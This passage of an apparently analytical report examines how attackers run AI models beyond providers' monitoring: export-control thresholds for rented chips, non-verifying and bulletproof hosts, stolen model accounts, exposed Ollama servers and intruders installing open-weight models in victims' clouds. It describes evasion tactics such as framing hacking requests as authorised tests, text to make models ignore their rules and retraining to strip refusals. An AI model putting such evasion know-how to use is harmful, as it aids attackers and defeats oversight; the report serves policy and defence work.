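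The memory formula gives the same answer. At 8 bits each, 8 trillion weights take up 8,000 GB, the full memory of 100 H100s, leaving no room for the conversation. With 4-bit weights, about 50 would be enough. Lambert concluded that far fewer people could get this hardware than could download the files. Better tools would reach the best attackers but not ordinary troublemakers. He warned that his estimates of size and price are not established facts.

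Saxe and Lambert could both be right about the hardware, since they were discussing models of very different sizes. Lambert's argument is reassuring, though, only if a model must be as large as Mythos to match its abilities. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth of the weights in his example, yet it matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. It did not match Mythos 5 at exploiting them, which is harder, so size may still matter for that task. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same number of weights, so hardware that is too small for today's best model may be enough for an equally capable one next year.

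Lambert's point holds for people with little money or skill. An eight-chip server costs far more than a laptop, and setting up a model of this size across several chips takes some expertise. But Saxe expects criminals to sell each other access to such servers, in which case most would not need to run their own.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted shipping advanced chips much more tightly than renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The new rule is meant to close this route,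 according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it took effect immediately while the public can still comment on it. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of computing to certain companies. Officials decide on applications case by case.

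The companies in question are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The export regulations list the embargoed countries, including China, as "Country Group D:5". A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would count as Chinese. Data centres and chip exporters therefore have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, much as banks look for beneficial owners.

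A supplier needs the licence only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers at that scale. In the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores the evidence. A supplier therefore can't escape the duty by not asking who a data centre's tenants are. But a supplier that investigates properly and is still deceived by a front company may not have that knowledge.

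A significant amount of computing is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, to stop operators from dividing one large installation on paper. It also covers a data centre that starts selling to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

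The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. It also requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters don't need this licence if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

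Large operators have already been affected. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes reports that data-centre companies with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. The paper also points out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

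### An eight-chip server against the threshold

US export rules use TPP to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either rate, in trillions, by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,840, which matches the figure in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. IFP notes that the H100 has the same TPP and differs from the H200 in memory. The strictest category of US chip export controls covers any single chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so both chips are far above the threshold.

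The threshold for remote access is on another scale:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

Eight H200s have a combined TPP of 126,720, or about 1% of the threshold. A data centre could supply 94 such servers to a Chinese company and stay below it. The 100 H100s in Lambert's example would reach 13% of it.

An official source supports the order of magnitude, although it gives only an upper limit. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Even at 21,000, the threshold would correspond to 571 chips, and an eight-chip server would reach only 1.4% of it.

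It is not entirely clear whether a data centre has to add up what it supplies to several Chinese companies. If it does, a small Chinese customer could help push a large data centre over the threshold. The supplier or the data centre would still have to get the licence, and officials considering the centre's business as a whole would have little reason to look closely at one server. The customer test does not cover an attacker who rents as an individual, or through a company genuinely headquartered elsewhere, however many chips they use.

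The bureau wants to prevent companies in listed countries from getting large-scale computing for advanced AI, and it mentions running models as well as training them. It cites "coordinated cyber-espionage" as one of the threats behind the rule. A state-backed company that wanted to run thousands of hacking agents at once might need enough chips to come under the rule. The rule has very little to do with someone who needs one copy of a model, but that doesn't make it badly designed.

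The January policy comes closer to covering small customers. To get a licence to export H200s to China, a company must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. It must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The notice sets no minimum amount of computing for these checks, but they apply only to chips that go to China or Macau under this policy.

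### Training thresholds are even further away

Like Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a threshold based on training. It would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it. The threshold still shows how much more computing it takes to train a frontier model than to run one.

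At about 80 billion operations per token, GLM-5.3 would need the following for an attack attempt as long as AISI's limit of 100 million tokens:

100 million tokens × 80 billion operations = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An attacker could make more than 12 million such attempts before reaching 10²⁶ operations. The estimate leaves out some extra work that long conversations require, but including it would not change the conclusion. An eight-chip H200 server can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so it would have to run at full speed for 200 years to reach the training threshold.

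A customer with the full 12,000,000 TPP could train a model of that size in a little over two years at full speed, though in practice it would take considerably longer. By this measure the November threshold is quite strict, because a company that stays below it at one data centre could not train such a model soon enough to be useful. The same amount of computing is ample for inference, because the developer has already paid for the training and an attacker can download the weights for free.

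Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals takes more computing than running it, but very little compared with the original training. A threshold based on training operations would also miss this retraining unless regulators set it extremely low or counted the operations the original developer used.

The Commerce Department would have to lower the remote-access threshold to about 1% of its present level to cover one eight-chip server. The lower threshold would also cover hospitals, universities and small companies in the listed countries that want to run an open-weight model on a rented machine. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal for cloud companies would also have applied to a single rented server, but would have been much less burdensome than applying for an export licence.

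## Providers that do not verify their customers

Non-KYC providers rent servers without verifying who their customers are. They range from two-person companies that never thought to ask for identification to criminal businesses that sell protection from the police, with several other kinds in between. The small companies will usually obey a court order, while the criminal businesses advertise that they won't.

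### Six kinds of provider

| Kind of provider | What it knows about the customer | What it could hand over | Whether it would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small host that asks only for an email address | Email address, payment, login addresses | All of these, and the contents of the server | Usually, if a lawful request arrives in time |
| Reseller of a larger cloud | Whatever it decided to ask | Its customer list, if it keeps one | Varies from one reseller to the next |
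| Marketplace for spare graphics chips | An account and a payment | Rental records, and the name of the chip's owner | Usually, if it has an office where the police can serve an order |
| Privacy-minded host | As little as it can | Very little | Yes, under a valid local order |
| Provider under an uncooperative government | Possibly a fully verified name | Possibly a complete file | To its own government, but rarely to a Western one |
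| Bulletproof host | Payments, messages, sometimes years of acquaintance | Potentially a lot | Not willingly |

Small hosts mostly skip identity checks because no general law requires them and a customer who pays a few dollars a month brings in too little to justify the work. Customers who pay by card are still not anonymous, because investigators can trace the payment to a bank.

A marketplace for spare chips lets owners of idle hardware rent it out. The owner might be a small data centre or someone with a few gaming computers. The marketplace holds the customer's account, but the machine stays with its owner, who usually doesn't know who is using it. Investigators may need help from both to learn what a customer did.

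Privacy-minded hosts and bulletproof hosts both officially know little about their customers, but they differ in how they respond to abuse. A privacy-minded host can shut down a phishing site within hours without learning who ran it. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from five other countries, defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. Some hosts are hard to place in either group. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes a range from hosts that ignore all oversight to hosts that answer some complaints and police requests so that they can plausibly deny helping criminals.

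A provider under an uncooperative government may still carry out careful KYC checks because its own authorities insist on them, then refuse to share the results with anyone else. The records are then of no use to a Western investigator, but the local police can use them to identify the customer.

Bulletproof hosts often know more than they admit, because they give customers personal service. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), a host called Virtualine worked closely with one customer to build a new website for illegal images. Police could use such a host's messages and payment records if they arrested its staff or seized its computers.

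### An investigation that ends at a reseller

Suppose again that a manufacturer traces a break-in to one internet address at 02:14 on 3 March. A Dutch data-centre company holds the address and leases it, as part of a block of 256, to a small hosting company in London. The Dutch company has a good file on this customer: a company registration, a director's passport and two years of payments from a business bank account.

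The Dutch company forwards the complaint. The London company replies the next day that it has closed the server, which satisfies the Dutch company. But the London company reuses the disk for another customer, so whatever the attacker left on it is gone.

The police now obtain an order for the London company's records. The director hands over everything the company has, which is an email address, the cryptocurrency wallet that paid for the server and a list of logins. The logins all come from a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays its customers' traffic so that it appears to come from the VPN's address. The police have identified two real companies, both of which did what the law required, but they still don't have the attacker's name. They can ask the email company and the VPN for records and try to trace the wallet, but each request may take weeks and may go to another country.

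The main problem in this case was that nobody had recorded the customer's identity, so no court order could produce it. The Dutch company's check did not help because it verified the reseller, not the reseller's customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have extended checks to foreign resellers of American computing, but a provider cannot supervise a reseller that poses as an ordinary customer.

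The director in London might also have been lying about who he was. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* describes how the administrator of First VPN Service, or 1VPNS, rented servers under false names, including "Maksim Sorin", because companies that had received complaints about 1VPNS might have refused to deal with him. 1VPNS then sold its infrastructure to ransomware groups and told them that it kept no logs of their identities or activities. An investigator tracing an attack through such a chain would have found a false name at one company and no customer records at the next.

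CISA and its partners report that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity that they have leased or stolen from legitimate companies. The Justice Department says that in March 2026 Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Under the plan, Virtualine would move the customer's server to an apparently unrelated shell company and switch it back on.

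Many bulletproof hosts take cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger, which investigators can use to trace payments. TRM Labs, a company that traces such transfers, studied Virtualine's income in 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that TRM attributed nearly 44% of the direct payments to a Russian drug marketplace, nearly 17% to a sextortion scheme and nearly 5% to ransomware. Almost 13% came from a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to conceal where they came from, which makes the trail much harder to follow. TRM linked the payments to criminal businesses, not individuals. To get a person's name, investigators generally need to follow the coins to an exchange that checked its customer's identity. Someone who makes one small payment to rent a server for a week leaves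 much less to analyse than a drug market does.

Better identity checks don't help when investigators already know who runs a hosting company but can't arrest them, as sometimes happens. Alexander Volosovik owned Media Land, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg, and the security company Intel 471 had known his real name since 2017. A US grand jury indicted him and two associates in December 2024. All three live in St Petersburg, and the United States and Russia have no extradition treaty, according to The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service*.

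### What happened to the hosts after sanctions

Governments that cannot arrest a host's owners can try to cut the host off from its suppliers. US sanctions freeze any property a host has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it. Sanctions can hurt even a Russian company, because much of its equipment may be outside Russia. Media Land's infrastructure also operated from China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

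The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that served the LockBit ransomware group, on 11 February 2025, in the first of that year's series of sanctions. The United States sanctioned the company and two of its administrators, according to The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination*. The United Kingdom sanctioned six Zservers members and a British front company, XHOST Internet Solutions, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*.

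On 1 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, another St Petersburg host, whose customers included ransomware groups and operators of password-stealing programs. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* says Aeza used its British branch to lease internet addresses to criminals. Within three weeks, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network. In November the Treasury concluded that Aeza had rebranded and was using a new British company, Hypercore, to evade the sanctions. It sanctioned Hypercore, two more front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and Aeza's new director, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

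The European Union sanctioned the hosting provider Stark Industries in May 2025. The company had already begun to reorganise. Recorded Future (2025) found that it rebranded nine days after the sanctions and transferred its assets to a company registered in the Netherlands. Moving there may have been a mistake, because Dutch investigators can search premises in the country as well as freeze accounts. NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that they raided the successor company on 22 May 2026, but a blog post is weak evidence for a police operation.

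The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land on 19 November 2025. The UK government's *UK smashes Russian cybercrime networks responsible for attacks on UK businesses* links the company's customers to ransomware attacks on targets including British telecommunications companies. The EU listed Volosovik on 13 July 2026. The next day, the United States unsealed the indictment and offered up to $10 million for information about links to foreign governments. By then the FBI and its partners had investigated the company for seven years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

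Volosovik's service seems to have broken down before any of the 2026 measures. In late April a customer complained on a criminal forum that it had been offline for several days. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) cites a Russian court record dated 30 April showing that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest in a financial fraud case. Regular customers left. Russian police had also arrested two of Aeza's leaders for hosting a drug marketplace. The UK government's description of Russia as a safe haven for cybercriminals is fair when the victims are foreign, but the arrests in Russia may have disrupted these hosts more than Western sanctions did.

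In 2026 authorities targeted infrastructure as well as money. European police took down 1VPNS's website and servers in May, with FBI support, and the US Treasury sanctioned the company and its administrator in July. In October the Justice Department seized Virtualine's main web domain. TRM Labs warned that losing a domain makes a host harder for customers to find but does not prove that the host has stopped working. The Justice Department said in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting the illegal image site.

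Sanctions and seizures have therefore made bulletproof hosting less stable but have not eliminated it. Recorded Future (2026) expected established hosts to keep operating because the business still makes economic sense. Intel 471 sees the old leading hosts giving way to a larger number of newcomers. Customers pay mainly for a host that can survive police pressure, and the new hosts have yet to show that they can. But they give investigators more companies to identify, and each may be gone before a government can prepare a sanctions listing.

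To make ordinary companies harder to exploit, CISA and its partners recommend that internet service providers check the identity and bank details of anyone who wants to lease infrastructure, for instance by asking for a one-cent payment. Providers should also make customers send a code from the email address or telephone number they have given, because bulletproof hosts often use ones that can receive messages but not send them. CISA and its partners suggest that defenders filter traffic from known malicious addresses, but warn against carelessly blocking whole networks, since a bulletproof host may occupy a small part of a legitimate network and can get a new network number within two to five business days.

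The agencies hope that such pressure will push criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests. This is a modest but sensible aim. The criminals may continue to commit crimes, but these providers can shut down their servers and preserve the evidence.

### Does someone running a model need a bulletproof host?

The official announcements about Aeza, Media Land and Virtualine describe hosting for malware, phishing and criminal marketplaces, but not customers running AI models. An attacker might also have a good reason to run a model elsewhere.

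Customers pay a bulletproof host mainly to ignore complaints. A phishing site needs this because its victims can see its address and report it. A server that only runs a model for its owner never contacts a victim, so it might write malware without anyone outside noticing and complaining to the host. An attacker could rent that server from an ordinary small company that would readily obey a court order, and launch the attack from a separate machine. Investigators would start from the attacking machine and might never reach the one running the model.

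If the model works as an agent and connects to the victim directly from its own server, the victim's logs would show that server's address. If the victim complained, the host would have to decide what to do. An attacker can avoid this by sending the agent's traffic through a relay, the kind of service 1VPNS sold.

Small hosts and resellers that ask customers few questions may matter more for private inference than bulletproof hosts do. Governments can also influence those small hosts and resellers much more easily, because most of them want to stay in business legally.

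### Buying answers instead of renting a server

Some sellers run an open-weight model on their own machines and charge customers for its answers. Those that do not verify their customers are non-KYC model providers, and they can see very different things than a compute provider can.

| | Renting a server | Buying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the model | The customer | The seller |
| Who can routinely read the prompts | The customer | The customer and the seller |
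| Who decides whether to keep logs | The customer | The seller |
| What the customer pays for | The whole machine, even when idle | The tokens used |
| What a police seizure could reveal | One customer's work | Many customers' work |

The seller receives every prompt in readable form, just as OpenAI or Anthropic does, so it could run classifiers, keep logs and warn victims. But no general US law requires a model provider to look for customers planning cyberattacks or to report those it finds. The large companies do this under their own policies, partly to protect their reputations. A seller that attracts customers by promising not to interfere has an incentive not to look or report, and if it operates abroad, US reporting duties probably don't apply to it.

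This arrangement is cheap because many customers share the same chips, but it requires them to trust a stranger. An attacker's prompts may contain stolen passwords, the target's name and a description of how to get in, all of which the seller could use or sell. Customers would find it hard to check a seller's promise to keep no logs. If the seller did keep them, police who seize its machines may get a record of many attacks at once. A careful attacker would therefore prefer a private server, so these sellers probably attract people with less money or skill.

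A customer may not know who is running the model. Some sellers could pass prompts on to another company's hosted model through their own account or a stolen one. That company would then see prompts from many unrelated people under a single account. It could not tell from the account who sent which prompt, but it could cut them all off by closing it.

A seller can be reputable without asking for identity documents. A company that hosts open-weight models for software developers might accept anyone with a working card and still block obvious abuse. That company would be much more useful to investigators than a seller that verified passports but ignored what its customers did.

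### Why honest people rent anonymously

When it announced sanctions against 1VPNS, the US Treasury accepted that VPNs have legitimate uses for privacy and security. People have similar reasons for wanting a server that isn't in their name.

A journalist might want to use a model to translate and search leaked documents without sending them to an AI company. If the newspaper rents a server under its own name, a government looking for the source knows which compute provider to approach. A dissident faces a greater danger, because the authorities could use a leaked or lawfully demanded customer file to find their home. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may also have good reason to keep their address out of company databases.

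Strict identity rules also exclude people who are willing to identify themselves but can't. They may be refugees who have lost their passports or stateless people who never had one. OpenAI's organisation verification accepted identity documents only from supported countries, so someone with a valid document from another country could also fail the check.

Many honest users need protection from one particular government, company or person, and might be safe with a provider in another country that verifies their identity and guards the records well. This works only as long as the provider can resist both hackers and foreign legal demands. If a dissident misjudges the provider, the harm may be irreversible, so some people want no record to exist at all. Having no record would also protect a ransomware group, and a host that doesn't know its customers can distinguish the group from a dissident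 only by how they behave.

### Chips, price and reliability

A host can easily replace an ordinary web server. Intel 471 says that criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers and rotate their addresses to evade blocklists. An eight-chip server that can run GLM-5.3 costs far more, and fewer companies have one. Its owner also has good commercial reasons to find out whether a customer will pay. A bulletproof host that loses such a machine can't quickly replace it.

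Spare gaming chips are poorly suited to running models of this size. A high-end gaming card has about 24 or 32 GB of memory. GLM-5.3's weights need 377 GB even when compressed to 4 bits, so a customer would need at least twelve of the larger cards or sixteen of the smaller ones. Either set has 384 GB in total, leaving only 7 GB for the conversation. The cards would also have to be in one machine or have very fast connections, because chips in different people's homes would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

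At Lambert's price, an eight-chip H100 server costs roughly $800 a day from a normal provider. A host that takes extra legal risks would presumably charge more, and a customer who has paid a criminal for a month in advance can't go to court if the server disappears after a week. Moving to a replacement also takes time. The 8-bit weights of GLM-5.3 take about 100 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and the customer must then set up the software again and recover the agent's work. The owner of a rented machine may also be able to look inside it, so an attacker who rents from a stranger to escape a company's monitoring may be exposed to monitoring by the stranger.

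These obstacles are much smaller for smaller models. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a single 80 GB chip, which costs about $100 a day at the same rate, and other models of that size have similar needs. Many more providers can supply one chip than eight, and a customer who asks for one attracts little attention. An attacker who accepts a weaker model can therefore use many more hosts, including ordinary ones that ask only for an email address.

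## Stolen accounts, exposed model servers and hijacked machines

An attacker can use someone else's server instead of renting one. The owner pays for it, and no provider holds a customer record for the attacker, even under a false name. How much else stays hidden depends on what the attacker has taken over.

An attacker who uses a stolen account for a hosted model hides their identity, but not their prompts, from the company running the model. An exposed model server is a machine running a model that anyone on the internet can query because nobody restricted access. Prompts sent to it don't reach any AI company, and only the server's owner could read them. An attacker may also break into a company's cloud account and install an open-weight model there. To the cloud company, this looks like a paying customer doing ordinary computing.

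| | Stolen account for a hosted model | Exposed model server | Open-weight model on a hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the prompts | The model provider | The server's owner | The machine's owner, by examining the machine |
| Whose name the records contain | The victim's | The owner's, if anyone's | The victim's |
| Who can end the access | The model provider or the victim | The owner, or the company that rents out the machine | The owner or the cloud company |

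### Stolen accounts and the people who sell them

In May 2024 the security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using someone else's AI service without permission, at the owner's expense. The word combines "LLM", short for "large language model", the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, with "cryptojacking", in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the early cases Sysdig describes, thieves broke into a company, stole its cloud credentials and checked which AI models they could use with them.

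Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day, which *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains was a modelled worst case. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has since investigated thefts that cost the victim more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports charges of $1 million at some organisations. Companies probably call in Mandiant only after a serious loss, so these figures are a poor guide to the usual loss.

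It would be hard for one person to use $100,000 worth of a hosted model in a day. AISI's long hacking runs, at 100 million tokens each, cost about $85 with an Opus model, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 1,200 of them. A bill of this size suggests that the thief is running a very large automated operation or, more likely, selling access to many other people.

Clark writes that by 2025 LLMjacking had become an industrialised black market that brokered billions of stolen tokens. Sellers use relays that forward customers' prompts to the model provider with stolen credentials, so the provider sees the relay's internet address and the victim's name.

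Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that Google found average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026. People evidently still pay for stolen access to hosted models even though they could download an open-weight model for free, presumably because the hosted models are better and the buyer needs no hardware.

Some stolen access keys come from programmers' computers. Mitchell describes password-stealing programs that now also look for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text. A thief can use such a key without the programmer's password or phone. Google also found a server where criminals were organising more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

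Sellers don't have to steal an account if they can find an AI service that anyone can use. Techzine reports that decoy services recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Pillar Security, the company that discovered the campaign, named it Operation Bizarre Bazaar and linked it to a supply chain of three connected actors that found open AI services, checked that they worked and made money from the access. Some of the services connected a model to a company's tools or data, so an intruder could reach the company's files as well as its model.

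The 35,000 sessions recorded by the decoy indicate how often attackers look for exposed servers, not the number of victims. But the traffic is heavy enough that the owner of an unprotected server should expect strangers to find it quickly.

A stolen account for a hosted model is a poor way to avoid monitoring, because the provider still monitors the account and the victim may notice the bill. But the attacker gains access to a better model than they could run themselves, along with the victim's good reputation. If the provider has vetted the victim for security work, the attacker may also face fewer refusals.

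### Counting the exposed servers

Many people run open-weight models to keep their prompts private, but some accidentally open their model to the whole internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, initially accepts requests only from the same machine. The owner can let other computers use it by changing one setting. Ollama does not require a password by default, so anyone who can reach the machine can then use its models.

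The best count of such machines comes from SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps the internet by scanning it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they searched for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days and recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different machines in 130 countries. The scans could also identify which models a server offered and what those models could do.

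The total overstates how many machines an attacker could use on a given day. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, appeared in the scans more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. An attacker who needs a model for several hours would mainly want these machines. Another 36% appeared only once, though some of these may be the same machine under a new address, because home internet addresses change. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 particularly capable machines that were online 87% of the time on average, or all but about three hours a day.

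It is harder to say where the machines are. When SentinelLABS sorted them by network type, 56% were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet providers. When it used broader categories, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecoms and residential networks. SentinelLABS regards both results as accurate, since a telecoms company's network can contain many different things. Either way, a large share of the machines are on networks where no cloud company could switch them off.

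SentinelLABS could not classify 16% of the machines by broad category or 19% by network type, and it concludes that nearly a fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous. That probably goes too far, because public registers usually list a holder for each block of internet addresses, so the owner of an unclassified machine may still be traceable. But knowing the type of network doesn't by itself identify the owner. If a machine is in someone's home, the register lists the internet provider, which knows its customer's name but won't normally give it to a researcher who wants to send a warning. The share of owners whom an outsider could not readily contact may therefore be much higher than a fifth.

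More than 48% of the machines reported that they could call tools, meaning that the model can produce commands for other software to carry out. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in its survey, because a stranger could use a model connected to other software to run code or read internal documents. But the self-reported figure only shows how many models can produce commands, and many of them may not be connected to anything valuable. The lack of a valuable connection matters less to an attacker who supplies their own tools and needs the model only to choose the next step.

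At least 201 servers ran models with standard instructions to ignore safety rules. The number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only servers whose instructions were publicly visible. Even so, few owners seem to have set up their servers for misuse, and most seem to have made a mistake.

### Two tools that used other people's models

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched an automated hacking tool connect to an exposed Ollama server and send it requests for about eight and a half hours. The tool returned two days later for three more sessions. It looked for software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in, relying on the server's model to make the decisions.

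The tool sent its full instructions with each request, so Sysdig could reconstruct nearly all of its design. Clark reports that the developer was still working on the tool. New stages appeared during the first day, and the developer rewrote others several times. The most-used stage, which ran well over a hundred times, searched captured files for passwords and other secrets.

The developer requested at least seven models, including hosted ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that an Ollama server does not offer. Clark concludes that the developer had built a tool that worked with any model and had pointed it at a free server instead of a paid service. This can save a lot of money when testing software that makes hundreds of requests per attack.

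The tool does not seem to have attacked any real victim. Its targets were all on private networks and included practice applications that the developer had apparently set up and addresses used for exercises in a well-known hacking course. The instructions described the work to the model as an authorised test. Clark regards this as a way to keep the model cooperative, but says the developer's intentions are unclear and could be legitimate. The server's owner clearly had not given permission, so using the server was illegal whatever the tool was for.

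There is much less doubt about the agent that the security company Symantec reported in October 2026. That summer, the agent's operators sent its full working instructions to a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators instructed the model to look for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and secretly install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent could continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions described around 74 tools, including some for controlling a network of infected machines.

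The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so they show what the operators wanted but not how often a real model managed to do it. Most of the 127,000 requests the decoy received came from people or programs looking for AI services, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files, rather than from this agent.

Symantec found that the operators were interested in several kinds of exposed system, including gateways through which a company's staff use its paid account with a hosted model. No AI company sees the attack if the agent uses a model on the owner's hardware, but a gateway passes the prompts on to the model provider, which will probably blame the company that holds the account. The operators had also prepared text meant to persuade a commercial model to ignore its rules. In both cases, Symantec points out, the victim pays and the operators avoid having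 their own account banned.

Both investigations succeeded because the attackers sent their instructions to a machine they knew nothing about. An attacker cannot easily tell a careless owner's server from a decoy, and a real owner may also keep logs. In May 2026, Sysdig investigated an attack in which an agent reached a company's internal database in four steps. The model was running elsewhere, so Sysdig could see what the agent did but not the prompts. Attackers who care about secrecy have good reason to avoid exposed servers, so cases like the first two probably involve mostly careless attackers.

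Owners usually notice less than Sysdig or Symantec. They could in principle read everything, but those who leave a server open by mistake rarely watch it. Clark expects such an owner to notice a busy machine and an open connection, but nothing that looks like an attack.

### UNC6508 and the models in its victims' clouds

An attacker who has broken into an organisation can install a model of their choice on its computers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which its threat intelligence group published on 8 September, describes the most important reported case. The case involves UNC6508, Google's name for an espionage group with links to China.

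Google observed intruders deploying open-weight models inside cloud environments they had compromised, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). This kept their prompts away from the monitoring that AI companies apply to their own services. Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, as Ticong (2026) also reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* omits this qualification, but quotes Google as saying more generally that the group is still researching how to use AI tools, "including using open models locally".

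None of these accounts includes the models' names, their size, how long they ran or what the intruders used them for. The observation is good evidence that a capable group has tried the method, but it does not show that the models helped much. Google's description of the group as still doing research is as consistent with an experiment as with regular use.

Google has traced the hacking group UNC6508's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that the group sought information on defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, among other subjects. Some victims did not discover the group for more than a year. In one case, it used stolen credentials to reach an administrator's account, then set up ordinary email rules that secretly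 forwarded selected messages. Google says it later disrupted the group's infrastructure and notified the affected organisations.

Research organisations are also good places to hide a model because they already use a lot of computing, and Ticong points out that their staff may easily overlook some more. The group has another reason to target them, since Infosecurity Magazine reports that it specifically looks for unpublished AI research.

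Criminals have also started new machines in a victim's account. In April 2026 an intruder used an exposed access token to get into a company's cloud account and started machines with powerful graphics chips at the company's expense. Mitchell describes what seems to be the same break-in and adds that the intruder switched on the company's AI services, installed software for using models and asked for a higher limit on graphics chips. The intruder seems to have wanted both hosted models and private hardware. The cloud provider could have seen the prompts to any hosted models it ran itself, but work on the new machines would have looked like any other customer's.

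### Why identity checks fail when the customer is the victim

Suppose a cloud company has carried out every step in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, and one of its customers is a medical research institute. The institute's name, address and payment details are genuine. It has no suspicious owners, it isn't on any sanctions list, and it has paid its bills for years. An intruder then logs in with a researcher's stolen credentials, starts a machine with AI chips and installs an open-weight model.

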